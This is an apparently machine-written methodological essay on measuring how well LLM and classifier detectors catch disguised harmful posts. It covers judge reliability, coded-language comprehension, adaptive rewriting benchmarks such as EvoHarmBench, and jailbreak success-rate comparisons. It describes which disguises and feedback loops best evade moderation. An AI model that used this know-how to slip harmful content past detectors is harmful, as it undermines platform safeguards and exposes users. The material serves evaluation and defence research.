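A language-model judge receives the two texts and a question in ordinary language, and returns a verdict or a score. It can in principle recognise idioms, hints and insults, and on some tasks it agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two annotators checked a judge's decisions about whether reworded texts were equivalent. The judge's agreement with the two annotators (kappa) was 0.68 and 0.64, and their agreement with each other was 0.63.

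A judge can agree well with human labels and still badly miscount valid evasions. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) used judges to check edited reviews that were supposed to change only one opinion, about the food or the service. The better judge matched the majority human label on 92% of pairs, slightly more than a single extra annotator would. The researchers accepted only edits that passed all of their requirements. By the human labels, 94% of accepted edits were correct, compared with 83% of all edits, but the rule rejected half of the correct ones. Some of these had other faults that the human labels didn't cover. If a judge behaved this way on 100 flips, 83 of them valid, it would accept about 44, and the evaluator would report little more than half the true number of evasions.

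The same researchers planted errors, such as reversed opinions and garbled text, and counted how often the judges missed them. For each kind of error, at most 10% got past both judges. Any evaluator can copy this test with little effort because the right answers are known in advance.

Subtler changes in meaning are harder to check. *FACTWASH* (2026) deals with AI systems that save hearsay in their notes as established fact. A model judged whether each note would mislead a later reader, and on notes from a real system it missed 14 of the 20 that a person had flagged. It tended to explain that the note preserved the core fact, which was true, but the note had dropped the doubt. A larger model did better but still didn't match the person. Disguises often do the opposite and add doubt, turning a flat accusation into something that "people are wondering about". A judge that looks only for the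 core claim would probably pass those as well, whether or not the accusation still had any force.

The wording of the judge's instructions is another source of error. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared phrasings of the same judging task that human reviewers considered equivalent, and found low consistency between the verdicts. An evaluator should therefore settle on the prompt before looking at results, publish it, and rerun at least a sample with two or three other phrasings.

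A judge's accuracy on plain text is a poor guide to its accuracy on disguised text. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a model judge matched human labels on 788 of 900 machine-written texts, or 87.6%, but those texts weren't rewritten to hide anything. A judge is often the same sort of model as the detector, so a disguise that works on the detector may also work on the judge. The judge then wrongly marks the text as having lost its meaning, and the most effective disguises are left out of the count of successful ones.

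Something like this may have happened when Zhu and colleagues filtered their altered comments. In the last step, they kept a text only if a small language model and a trained toxicity classifier both labeled it toxic. The language model was right 76% of the time. The step cut the collection from 401,782 texts to 264,672 and raised the share that people considered toxic from 88.0% to 94.2%. That means about 353,000 texts were toxic before the step and 249,000 after it, so about 104,000 of the 137,000 removed texts, or about three quarters, were toxic. The shares come from samples of 200, so these counts are only estimates, but the filter evidently discarded far more toxic texts than non-toxic ones.

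### Testing EvoHarmBench's judge

Jian and colleagues published enough detail about the EvoHarmBench judge for others to examine it closely. The judge receives the original and the rewrite together and gives a rating from 1 to 5, which is converted to a score between 0 and 1. The cut-off is 0.5, equivalent to a rating of 3. For advertising, a 3 can mean that the contact details are mostly there but take a lot of reasoning to recover.

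The judge is also the model that writes the rewrites, and its scores help decide which rewriting strategies survive. Strategies that exploit its mistakes will therefore tend to survive too. For this reason it's important to test the judge on the final texts, as Jian and colleagues did. They drew 520 of them, half with scores of at least 0.5 and half with lower scores. Two annotators labelled whether each still conveyed the original harmful intent, and a supervisor made the final decision. After dropping the texts that a detector had caught, they had 438:

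| | People: harmful | People: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: meaning kept | 228 | 44 | 272 |
| Judge: meaning lost | 128 | 38 | 166 |
| Total | 356 | 82 | 438 |

Precision, the share of accepted texts that really were harmful, is 228/272, or 83.8%. Recall, the share of harmful texts that the judge accepted, is 228/356, or 64.0%. The judge was right about 228 + 38 = 266 of the 438 texts, an accuracy of 60.7%. Jian and colleagues point out that answering "harmful" every time would have been right for 356 texts, or 81.3%.

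On texts that had already got past a detector, the judge's verdict carried almost no information about whether a text was harmful. Of the texts the judge approved, 83.8% were harmful (its precision), but so were 77.1% of those it rejected (128 of 166). The difference is less than 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of nearly 8, and kappa is about 0.07.

Jian and colleagues nevertheless call their success rate a conservative lower bound, because the judge missed 128 harmful texts and wrongly accepted only 44. That is true of the sample, where the judge counted 272 harmful texts and people counted 356. But the sample contains so many rejected texts because Jian and colleagues chose to draw half of it from low scores. The main results have a different mix. On average, 80.3% of all rewrites got past the leading detectors and satisfied the judge, so the rewrites that got past and did not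 satisfy the judge can't exceed 19.7%. If x is their share, then

corrected rate = 80.3% × 83.8% + x × 77.1%

The corrected rate is 67.3% if x is 0 and 82.5% if x is at its maximum of 19.7%. For the published 80.3% to be a lower bound, x must be at least 16.8%, so the detectors must have missed more than 97% of all rewrites, harmful or not. This is possible, but readers can't check it from the main results, which give only the combined rate. The condition is easier to meet for a single model with a lower rate. GPT-5.5's published rate of 73.1% would be a lower bound if it missed at least 88% of the rewrites.

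The calculation assumes that precision was the same for the seven leading models as for all thirteen in the sample. If we allow for sampling error in the precision, the bottom of the range could be about 64%. That would still be a very high evasion rate, so these detectors still do badly against repeated rewriting, but 80.3% can't be described as a lower bound. A more general correction for judge error would also need data on the judge's mistakes on texts that the detector caught, which this sample leaves out.

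The table's "meaning kept" row also contains more texts than the described sampling allows. Jian and colleagues say they drew 260 texts with scores of at least 0.5, and removing those that a detector caught could only lower that number. The row adds up to 272, so at least 12 texts are unaccounted for. Perhaps some scores changed when the researchers ran the judge again, or the sampling differed from the description. If 12 texts don't belong in the row, precision would be between 83.1% (if all 12 are harmful) and 87.7% (if none are), and the bottom of the corrected range would move to between 66.7% and 70.4%. The discrepancy is too small to determine whether the result holds, but Jian and colleagues could resolve it by publishing the score, the detector's decision and the human label for each of the 520 texts.

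## Measuring whether the intended readers still understand

A judge may decide that a disguised text has lost its harmful meaning only because the judge doesn't know the code, which the sender's intended readers may know well.

Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha’s Digital Language*, measured this kind of gap with 100 expressions that children use online. One is "let him cook", which can encourage a player or mock one. Three groups interpreted the expressions, and the researchers scored how well each group recognised the basic meaning, its changes with context and its possible harm:

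| Readers | Basic meaning | Context | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 users aged 11 to 14 | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| 18 parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| 12 professional moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |

Moderators with these scores would be poor judges in an evasion test. They knew roughly what most of the expressions meant but missed most of the possible harm, so they would dismiss many valid evasions as harmless. Four language models, all now outdated, scored between 32.5% and 42.3% on harm and would have done little better.

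The true gap may be smaller. The children explained the expressions in their own words, with screenshots to help, while the adults filled in an online questionnaire. The correct answers were interpretations that young users had validated, and 24 children of the same ages had taken part in focus groups about the expressions. If these were the same 24 children who were tested, the study partly graded them against their own explanations.

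### Why disguise costs readers

The children had common ground, or shared knowledge, that the adults lacked. People acquire it by belonging to the same community or sharing an experience. In *Referring as a collaborative process* (1986), Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs describe how people in conversation use common ground to keep their joint effort low. The speaker offers a simple phrase, and if the listener doesn't understand, they revise it together.

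Disguised wording takes more effort to understand, and a stranger puzzled by a public post will more likely scroll on than ask the writer to explain. Each additional disguised word therefore risks losing some readers.

Fillies and colleagues express the trade-off between understanding and detection as two falling curves. If d is the amount of disguise, counted in altered words, the share of readers who understand the message is approximately

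U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

β is the amount of disguise at which half the readers still understand, since the exponent is then zero and U is 1/2. α sets how steeply understanding falls around that point. With β = 3 and α = 1, 73% of readers understand a message with two altered words and 27% understand one with four. With α = 5, the figures are 99% and 1%. More common ground raises β and moves the whole curve to the right, so the same readers can understand a more heavily disguised message.

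The detection curve, D(d), gives the chance that a detector flags the message. It has the same shape, with its own midpoint and steepness. A sender who wants readers to understand the message and the detector to miss it does best where U(d) × (1 − D(d)) is largest. Fillies and colleagues call the point at which most readers stop understanding the message the "Majority Understandable Modulation", and expect the sender's best choice to be just before it. In their results, though, they use the same name for the point at which a model stops detecting most messages, so anyone quoting one of their thresholds should check which curve it belongs to.

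### Seven disguises and seven language models

To test the model, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, each 10 to 15 words long. They included a sentence only if GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, classified it as misinformation. GPT-4o also picked the six words in each sentence that contributed most to that classification. A researcher then disguised one to five of those words, starting with the most important, using each of seven techniques from the taxonomy in Fillies and Paschke's *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak* (2024). This produced 20 × 5 × 7 = 700 texts.

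Seven language models served as both detectors and readers. As detectors, they said whether each text contained misinformation, and the majority of three answers counted. As readers, they tried to restore each altered word. A restored word counted as correct only if its similarity to the original was above 95%. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model:

| Disguise | Altered words at which it misses half the sentences | Altered words at which it fails to restore half of them |
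|---|---|---|
| Code word | 2.7 | 0.85 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Respelling as another real word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Abbreviation | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.76 |
| Sound-alike spelling ("Kovit") | 5.2 | Not reached |
| Respelling as a non-word | Not reached | Not reached |

A threshold of 0.85 words means that GPT-4o-mini restored a single code word less than half the time. The threshold of 5.2 for sound-alike spellings is an extrapolation, because the test used at most five words. The curve implies that GPT-4o-mini still flagged about 54% of sentences with five such spellings.

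Code words score very low on the sender's formula. With one code word, the fitted curves imply that GPT-4o-mini restores the word 30% of the time and misses 7% of the sentences, so about 2% of messages succeed on both counts. Fillies and colleagues report an observed restoration rate of 40%, which would raise that share to about 3%. With three code words, the model misses 61% of the sentences but restores almost none of the words. With five sound-alike spellings, it misses 46% of the sentences and still restores most of the words, so at least 23% of messages succeed.

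On these figures, odd spellings would work better than code words for a sender addressing strangers, but the sender would have to respell a third to a half of the sentence to get past this detector about half the time. Code words would suit only a group that had already learned them. The same pattern held for code words in all seven models. Hiding half the sentences took 1.7 to 3.7 code words per sentence, but only 0.5 to 1.2 were enough to make half the altered words unrecoverable. The result for sound-alike spellings was less consistent. Llama failed to restore half of them at 4.6 per sentence, and Ministral and Qwen at about 3.0.

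### What the curves leave out

The detection results are easier to trust than the understanding results, because restoring the exact word is a poor test of understanding. If the original says "mask", the paraphrase says "face covering" and the reader restores "face mask", the reader fails despite having understood. GPT-4o-mini could not reliably restore even one paraphrased word, yet it still flagged most sentences with four words paraphrased. Probably most of this gap arose because the model understood the paraphrase and answered with a different word. That is a simpler explanation than the suggestion by Fillies and colleagues that language models can detect misinformation without understanding it.

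Another difference between the two curves is that detection is measured on the whole sentence and understanding only on the altered words. A reader who can't restore one word in a 15-word sentence may still get the point from the other 14.

Code words were at a further disadvantage because the readers had no chance to learn them. Real code words such as "accountant" spread because people explain them to one another or see them used repeatedly. The experiment instead measured how well a model guesses an unfamiliar code word from a single sentence. It did not vary how much knowledge writers and readers shared, so the claim that shared knowledge shifts the curve to the right remains untested.

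Each curve is fitted to only six points, one for the plain text and one for each of the five levels of disguise. The detection rate at each level comes from 20 sentences, so a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. A smooth curve can fit these points closely and still give the wrong threshold.

Some of the published thresholds also need checking. The detection threshold for code words and GPT-4o-mini is 2.71 words in the main results but 3.70 in an appendix. Values of exactly 5.1 and 6.0 recur, and are probably the upper limits of the fitting procedure rather than measurements. Three understanding thresholds are negative, which would mean that the model failed to understand half the words before any were disguised. Ministral and Qwen come from different companies, yet their understanding thresholds match to four decimal places for five of the seven disguises. Until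 someone explains the match, it is safer not to count them as two independent readers.

### How much people recover

Readers can follow a disguised message without recovering its exact words. In *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015) took 608 posts that a Chinese social network had censored and replaced the sensitive words with sound-alikes. Twenty-two native speakers produced 1,824 readings, three for each post. They reported difficulty in only 52 readings (2.85%), and for 605 of the posts most readers reported none. However, they recovered all the original words in only 539 readings (29.55%), even though the scoring accepted partial matches.

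The same readings therefore give an understanding rate of 30% or 97%, depending on the measure. Exact recovery is too strict, but 97% is probably too high, because readers only said whether they had difficulty and nobody checked whether they had understood the post correctly. The instructions also told them that some words had been replaced with sound-alikes, a hint that an ordinary reader wouldn't get.

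Emoji may also be easier for people than the model's results suggest. In *The processing of emoji-word substitutions*, Scheffler, Brandt and colleagues (2022) had people read sentences one word at a time, some with an emoji in place of a word, and found that the emoji did not reduce comprehension. According to ScienceAlert, the 53 native German speakers took 804 milliseconds to read an emoji and 456 to read the word it replaced. Fillies and colleagues replaced up to five words in a sentence, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But the extra third of a second shows that a disguise can slow readers down even when they still understand it, and a test that records only right and wrong answers would not detect the delay.

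Familiarity with emoji did not always help people read faster. Ruhr University Bochum's *Emojis can replace words in text* reports that when an emoji stood for a word that merely sounds like the name of the thing pictured, frequent emoji users read the sentence as slowly as everyone else. An evaluator looking for insiders should therefore test whether people know the particular code instead of asking how much time they spend online.

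### A test with insiders and outsiders

A better experiment would recruit readers from inside and outside the community and confirm their status with a short quiz on coded terms that don't appear in the test. The date of the test also matters, because someone who didn't understand a term last year may understand it now. In *Who leads?*, Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues studied two Swedish forums and found that dog whistles appeared in the more radical one first.

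Each participant should see only one version of a text, because anyone who has read the plain version will understand the disguised one. Some would see it in plain form and others at different levels of disguise, always with the surrounding posts a real reader would see. The set should also include harmless texts with the same wording, to identify participants who suspect a hidden meaning everywhere. To test common ground directly, the evaluator could give a glossary to a random half of the outsiders. If Fillies and colleagues are right, the glossary should raise β for that half.

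The main question should be open: "What is the writer saying? Answer in your own words." Before the test, the evaluator writes down the point that a correct answer must contain. Scorers then check each answer for that point, without knowing which version or group the answer came from, so a clear paraphrase counts as understanding. *Distributional properties of political dogwhistle representations in Swedish BERT* (Hertzberg et al., 2022) uses a related method, a survey in which members of the Swedish public replaced words to show how they understood dog whistles.

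Researchers should report the average share of readers who understood each text as well as any majority verdict, because a vote among a few readers is unreliable. If 60% of insiders understand a text, the majority of a random group of three will fail to understand it 35% of the time, and the majority of a group of 15 will fail 21% of the time. Researchers should also report the share who understood the plain version, since some readers misread plain text too.

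Insiders and outsiders need separate scores, especially for dog whistles. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* analyses these in terms of sensitivity and specificity. In this test, sensitivity would be the share of insiders who understand the coded meaning, and specificity would be the share of outsiders who don't.

The evaluator also has to check whether each text that the detector missed was understood by its intended readers. Suppose a detector misses 120 of 200 disguised texts, and most insiders understand 150 of the 200. Multiplying the two rates, 60% × 75%, suggests that 45% of the texts, or 90, are both missed and understood. The true number could be anywhere from 70 to 120. It will be near 70 if the wording that gets past the detector also tends to confuse readers, and near 120 if readers understand almost everything the detector misses.

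## Testing against an adversary who keeps rewriting

Most of the tests described so far disguise each text once and record the detector's decision. On a platform, someone whose post is removed can reword it and try again. An adaptive test imitates this by using the detector's decisions to revise each disguised text.

### Why a fixed test set ages

A fixed test set is easy to rerun and lets an evaluator compare detectors on identical texts. It becomes less informative as users invent wording it doesn't include and developers train on its examples.

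*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and concluded that most got worse at detecting hate over the period. GPT-4o's F1 score for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. But F1 also falls when hateful posts become rarer in the sample, because the same false positive rate then produces more false flags for each correct one. The published scores imply that hateful posts fell from about half of the sample in 2017 to about 30% in 2022. They also imply that GPT-4o caught about 80% of the hateful posts in both years, while its false positive rate rose from about 30% to 36%, and that mT0-large, an older open model, caught about 48% in both years. For these two models, the falling F1 scores don't show that newer hate was harder to catch.

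Their second experiment is better evidence of ageing. They replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a newly coined term of the same meaning, and six of the 20 models then classified more than 10% of the sentences differently. Rankings on four fixed hate speech tests, including HateCheck, poorly predicted which models did best in either experiment, though the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a modest relationship.

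Even a new test set, if it is fixed, can't adapt to the detector. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) treats non-adaptive attacks as a useful baseline that misses how a resourceful adversary adjusts to a known defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that fixed tests alone are not enough to show that a defence is robust. Both papers deal with attacks on chatbots, but people who post on a moderated platform can adapt in the same way.

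### What an adaptive test has to specify

The test result depends heavily on what the rewriter learns from each attempt. A detector may return a verdict, a score or a written reason. Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues explain in *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) why scores help an adversary more than verdicts do. Suppose a rewording lowers a text's score from 0.95 to 0.75 and the threshold is 0.7. A rewriter who sees the score knows the change helped, while one who sees only the verdict knows only that the text was still flagged. A written reason can be even more useful, because it may name the phrase that got the text flagged.

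More attempts raise the chance of success even if the rewriter learns nothing from them. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 46% for 12 attempts. To measure the effect of feedback, the evaluator therefore needs a comparison run with the same number of attempts and no feedback. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks on chatbots, finds that success rates partly reflect how much searching each attack was allowed.

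The evaluator also has to report which model did the rewriting, because a model that writes clumsily or refuses the task will make any detector look robust.

Finally, an evaluator can attack each text separately or develop one strategy for a group of similar texts. Attacking texts separately resembles the behavior of a sender determined to publish one message. A shared strategy is more like a trick that spreads among users, and it is harder to find because the same instructions have to work on many texts. The evaluator can also test a shared strategy more strictly by trying it on texts that weren't used to develop it.

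### EvoHarmBench's design and results

EvoHarmBench, which a team at Alibaba published in August 2026, uses shared strategies. Jian and colleagues started with 5,002 posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. Each post had escaped moderation until a user reported it, and a language model had screened the collection for signs of deliberate disguise. The posts fall into five categories of about 1,000 each, which are divided into 229 groups in total. Each group contains 5 to 25 posts with similar meanings and disguises.

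In each of 12 rounds, a language model rewrites all the posts in a group using one shared instruction. The detector returns a verdict and a reason for each rewrite, and a judge scores how recognisable the harmful intent remains. The language model then proposes a new instruction, which replaces the old one only if it raises the group's average score. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp does the rewriting, judging and revising for every detector, so that differences in the results come mainly from the detectors.

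The main measure, ASR@Readable, is the share of rewrites that the detector fails to flag and the judge scores at least 0.5 out of 1. It is a valid evasion rate over all the texts, including posts the detector would have missed without rewriting.

Jian and colleagues tested 13 language models as detectors, including seven leading models and six versions of small open models. The seven leading models missed an average of 38.4% of the unchanged posts, ranging from 31.7% for GPT-5.5 to 43.3% for GLM 5.1. After 12 rounds of rewriting, their average ASR@Readable was 80.3%, ranging from 73.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 88.8% for GLM 5.1. In 139 of the 229 groups, the average across the seven models was above 80%.

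| Category | Average of seven models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 91.7% | 78.9% (GPT-5.5) | 98.5% (GLM 5.1) |
| Gambling and fraud | 89.8% | 71.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 97.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| Advertising | 82.2% | 79.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 87.2% (GLM 5.1) |
| Spam | 78.0% | 61.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 91.6% (GLM 5.1) |
| Abuse | 62.5% | 46.8% (GPT-5.5) | 78.6% (GLM 5.1) |

Abuse had by far the lowest rate. The detectors may have caught more of the rewritten insults, or more of the insults may have lost their force, and we can't tell which from a combined rate.

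Most of the gain in the success rate came in the first few rounds, after which the rate levelled off. The early gain is more informative than the levelling, some of which was inevitable because the procedure discards any revision that fails to raise the score and the rate cannot exceed 100%.

Jian and colleagues attribute the rise in success rate from 38.4% to 80.3% to iterative adaptation. But their baseline involves no rewriting, so the rise includes any effect of the first rewrite, which was made before the detector had given any feedback. The success rate of that first rewrite, which they plot as round 0, would be a fairer baseline.

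Three small models improved little, if at all, after fine-tuning on ordinary moderation data, which consisted of 5,000 posts from a real platform, half of them harmful. ASR@Readable fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for Qwen3-4B, but it rose from 91.2% to 91.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 90.6% to 92.5% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A final score taken after 12 rounds may not show some improvement, since a model that took twice as many rounds to defeat might end up with the same rate. The training may also have been too weak to improve even ordinary detection, which could be checked by comparing how many of the unchanged posts these models missed before and after training.

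### Changing the rewriter and the detector

Jian and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.1 Pro with three rewriting models to see how much the result depended on the choice of model. ASR@Readable was 73.0% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 39.9% with Qwen3-32B and 12.3% with GPT-5.5. Gemini had missed 37.1% of the same posts with no rewriting, so Qwen3-32B did barely better than no rewriting and GPT-5.5 did far worse. An evaluator who had only those two models would have concluded that Gemini resists adaptive rewriting well.

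GPT-5.5's rate is low mostly because it declined, wrote a harmless version or returned a warning in 79.5% of cases. About three in five of the remaining 20.5% succeeded. Each model also judged its own rewrites, so the three rates may differ partly because some models judged more strictly than others.

Jian and colleagues also tested whether rewrites developed against one detector worked on another. They took 1,000 final rewrites for each of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and submitted them unchanged to the other two. ASR@Readable was between 48.7% and 55.4%, compared with 72.3% to 76.6% on the detector they were developed against.

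They calculate that the rewrites kept 66% to 73% of their effectiveness against a second detector. This overstates how well the rewrites transferred, because the second detector would have missed about a third of the posts anyway. Claude, for instance, missed 36.2% of the unchanged posts, and its ASR@Readable on rewrites made for GPT-5.5 was 50.3%, a rise of 14 points. Rewrites made for Claude itself produced a rise of 37 points. Across all six combinations, the rise was 14 to 21 points, or roughly 40% to 50% of what targeted rewriting achieved. The three models evidently share some weaknesses, but at least half of the gain came from fitting the rewrites to one detector.

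### What lies behind the 80.3%

People had already disguised the starting posts well enough to get past a platform's moderation. The rise from 38.4% to 80.3% therefore measures the move from one disguise to another, and the 38.4% is not a miss rate on plain text. Jian and colleagues could add a plain-text baseline fairly easily, because their annotators wrote out the original meaning of every post in direct language. Running the detectors on those versions would show how much of the harm they recognise when it isn't disguised.

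The strategies were also scored on the posts used to improve them, which likely inflated their scores. An average group has about 22 posts. If 13 strategies each worked on 70% of such posts in the long run, their scores on a sample of 22 would differ by luck, and the best would average about 85% if the scores were independent. Scores on the same posts are not independent, so the real inflation is probably smaller. Jian and colleagues repeated the procedure three times on 20 groups and got nearly the same rates each time, but they used the same posts in every run, so the repeats don't show how well the strategies work on new posts. Developing each strategy on half of a group and scoring it on the other half would test this.

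Few real users get as much feedback as this rewriter did. It received the detector's reason for every decision and, over the initial attempt and 12 rounds, about 280 verdicts for an average group. A person usually learns only that a post was removed, and an account that posted so many violations would probably be banned. Groups of users can pool what they learn, though, so the test may resemble a community's behaviour over months more than one person's in an afternoon.

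The detectors had instructions to pass a post when the evidence was insufficient. Jian and colleagues point out that the same instructions applied to the unchanged posts, so leniency alone can't explain the rise. Leniency could still have made the rise larger, because a rewrite only had to create enough doubt. The advertising policy also permits vague invitations to get in touch if they contain no identifiable contact details, so a detector could follow the policy correctly and pass a rewrite that the judge counts as a successful evasion.

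The 80.3% figure also doesn't measure semantic evasion alone, because both the original posts and the rewrites mix respellings and split characters with metaphors and reframing, and the results don't separate them. A detector that undid the spelling changes first might do much better or hardly better. EvoHarmBench contains no harmless posts, so it gives no false positive rates. The human check of its judge leaves the true evasion rate uncertain by several points in either direction.

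### Other adaptive tests

In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) gave their rewriter much less help. It attacked systems that check claims against evidence, and for each claim it saw only yes-or-no verdicts and could make at most ten queries. Rewrites also had to pass automatic checks on meaning and coherence. Against modern systems, the rewriter succeeded 19.95% to 40.34% of the time, compared with 14.55% to 35.92% for a version without iteration. Most of the success therefore came from rewriting without iteration, although iteration added 10.24 percentage points against one of the more robust systems. The rates count both false claims that a system came to accept and true claims that it came to reject, but only the accepted false claims are evasion.

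In *CAMOUFLAGE*, an earlier version of this work, the rewriter's average success rate across four systems was 46.92%. Judging by the later figures, one outdated system, which the rewriter fooled 97.02% of the time, seems to have pulled that average up.

In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, programs altered machine-written hate speech one text at a time in response to the detector. Most of the programs needed more than 100 queries per text. Paraphrasing needed only about 16, but it often destroyed the meaning. The researchers read ten paraphrases aimed at Perspective API and found that four were no longer hateful. Success rates were about 5 points lower against OpenAI's newer moderation model than against its predecessor, but even the weakest program, which only changes characters, got 71.1% of the texts past the newer model.

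The same study shows how much the results of an adaptive test can depend on its sample. When the researchers replaced the 120 texts from the original HateBench experiment with 120 new ones, success rates fell by 6.2 points on average. They suspect the original sample was flawed, because the earlier team had selected texts at a lower threshold than the one used in the attacks. As a result, six of the 120 counted as successes against OpenAI's older model before anyone had altered them. But those six texts can't explain most of the drop. Even the weakest program succeeded on two thirds of the new texts against OpenAI's newer model, so attacks on about four of the six would probably have succeeded anyway, and the other two add less than 2 points. Chance differences between two small samples could account for much of the rest.

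Kang and colleagues measured semantic and lexical disguise separately, which EvoHarmBench doesn't do. They used verdicts from GPT-4o-mini to train their model to write more indirect toxic replies, and didn't use the seven detectors from the final test in training. This semantic stage raised every detector's miss rate by 6 to 12 percentage points. A further stage that respelled words or replaced them with emoji raised the average miss rate by only 1.1 points, to 69.48%. Spelling tricks may have a larger effect on plainer text, since the detectors were already missing two thirds of these replies.

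Detectors kept out of training may not be fully independent of it. The two largest increases were for Qwen3-8B, which Kang and colleagues had used to build their writer, and GPT-5.4, which comes from the same company as GPT-4o-mini. With only seven detectors, this could be a coincidence, but evaluators would benefit from including some detectors from unrelated developers.

EvoHarmBench's judge reads the original beside the rewrite, so it may recognise a meaning that an ordinary reader would miss. *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by testing whether the recipient can recover the message. In one scenario, two language models had to arrange the sale of a pet while a moderator model stopped any conversation it recognised as pet trading and gave its reasons. A round scored zero unless the pair completed five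 exchanges. If they did, the score was the share of details, such as the animal and the meeting place, that each had correctly understood from the other.

The pairs played 50 rounds and improved most clearly in the first ten. Their later scores went up and down because the simulation kept introducing new strategies instead of accepting only improvements. The models are now old. The same model also wrote and read the messages, so a pair may have succeeded with hints that would have puzzled a person.

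## Comparing detectors fairly

A detector with an evasion rate of 45% isn't necessarily easier to evade than one with a rate of 30%. The difference could come from the test texts, the number of attempts, the judge, the thresholds or chance. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates in jailbreaking, and both apply to detectors. The two rates must estimate comparable quantities (conceptual coherence), and each estimate must be accurate (measurement validity).

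### What the rates estimate

A detector's measured miss rate estimates its miss rate on some wider population of attacks. In jailbreaking, researchers can define this population mainly by the harmful requests it contains. For semantic evasion, they must also define a population of wordings, which is much harder. An evaluator can draw a random sample of reported threats, but not of all the ways to word a threat, because nobody can list them and people keep inventing more. The claim that a detector misses 30% of disguised threats therefore has no definite meaning unless the evaluator specifies whose disguises it covers.

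Researchers can compare detectors on what the users of a particular platform wrote in a particular month, or on the output of one rewriting model with published instructions. The platform cares about its users' posts, but the ones its detector missed are hard to find. Other researchers can reproduce the rewriting model's output, but the result may not hold for disguises that people invent. Either choice allows a coherent comparison if both detectors are tested on the same texts. Repeating the test with two or three other rewriters would show whether the ranking depends on which rewriter is used.

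Comparing kinds of disguise is harder. If a detector misses 60% of metaphors and 20% of euphemisms, the metaphors in the test may have been more obscure, and the detector may not be especially weak on metaphor. Chouldechova and colleagues raise this objection to claims that a chatbot is more vulnerable in one area of risk than another. They accept such a comparison if each set of requests matches what real users send, but it then measures how often harm occurs in practice, not which kind of harm is intrinsically harder to stop.

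The test texts must also be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests. Chatbots had answered between 31% and 52% of them without a jailbreak. Ten of the requests were about political activities, and they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly allowed in two. A test that labelled texts like these as harmful would penalise whichever detector applied the policy most accurately.

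### One attempt against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods, which had success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method produced 392 responses to each request (eight from each of 49 model settings), and a scoring model picked the most promising one. The second method produced a single response. To show how much repeated attempts matter, they use the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each has probability p. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives about 98%. The two success rates therefore estimate different quantities, and the gap between them doesn't show that the first method is better.

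They also sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, an old Meta model, 50 times each at a setting that makes its responses very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 responses succeeded. The best of 17 jailbreaking methods in an earlier study reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. A new rewriting method for evading detectors needs a similar baseline, such as ordinary paraphrases with the same number of attempts. Resubmitting identical text would not work as a baseline, because most classifiers would give it the same score every time.

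Two detectors can have the same evasion rate after one attempt per text but very different rates after ten. Suppose each new rewrite of any text has a 20% chance of getting past detector A, while detector B misses every rewrite of a fifth of the texts and catches every rewrite of the others. Both have an evasion rate of 20% after one attempt. After ten, the rate is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, for A and still 20% for B. An evaluator should therefore allow the same number of attempts per text against both detectors and publish the evasion rates after one attempt, after ten and after the maximum number allowed. Discarded drafts count as attempts if the detector's response to them influenced which draft the evaluator kept.

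### When the judge's errors differ

The choice of judge can reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreaking study in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% against Haiku and 36% against Sonnet.

A single judge can also mislead if it makes different errors on the two systems. Suppose a share α of the rewrites that a detector missed really kept their harmful meaning. The judge accepts some fraction of these, its true positive rate (TPR). It also wrongly accepts some fraction of the remaining 1 − α, its false positive rate (FPR), which is separate from the detector's own false positive rate. Adding the two groups gives the share that the judge can be expected to accept:

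expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply the formula to two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. Their judge is right 80% of the time on each system, yet the expected rates are 60% and 46%. Those figures imply a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on one system, and 76% and 16% on the other:

- 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60
- 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

A judge's errors could easily bias a comparison between detectors, because detectors miss different texts. If one detector mostly misses faint hints, a judge that tends to reject faint hints will make that detector look harder to evade.

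If the judge's error rates are known, the evaluator can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

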